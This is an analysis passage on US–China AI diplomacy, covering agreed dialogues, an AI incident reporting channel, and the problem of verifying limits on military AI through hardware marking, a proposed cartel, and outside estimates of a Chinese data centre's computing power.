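The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing its development. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which the White House calls the exchanges a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls them an "AI" dialogue. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also promised to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens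 humanity.

An incident channel could prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But neither government could learn from the channel whether the other was holding back, so it would do little to build the trust that restraint requires. ChinaTechNews reports that some Chinese officials have privately raised the idea of arms control for AI, though nobody knows how it would work.

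The main obstacle to limiting military AI is checking compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, explain that military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks, and rewards members with access to markets. A government that expects AI to decide the next war has an obvious reason to hide military work in civilian data centres.

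Cottier and Bye found a large data centre at Horinger, dated its construction and estimated its computing power without China's help. Outside checks like this might be enough to police a limit on the number of very large data centres. But their highest estimate was almost four times their lowest, and counting cooling towers can't show whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a model for the army.
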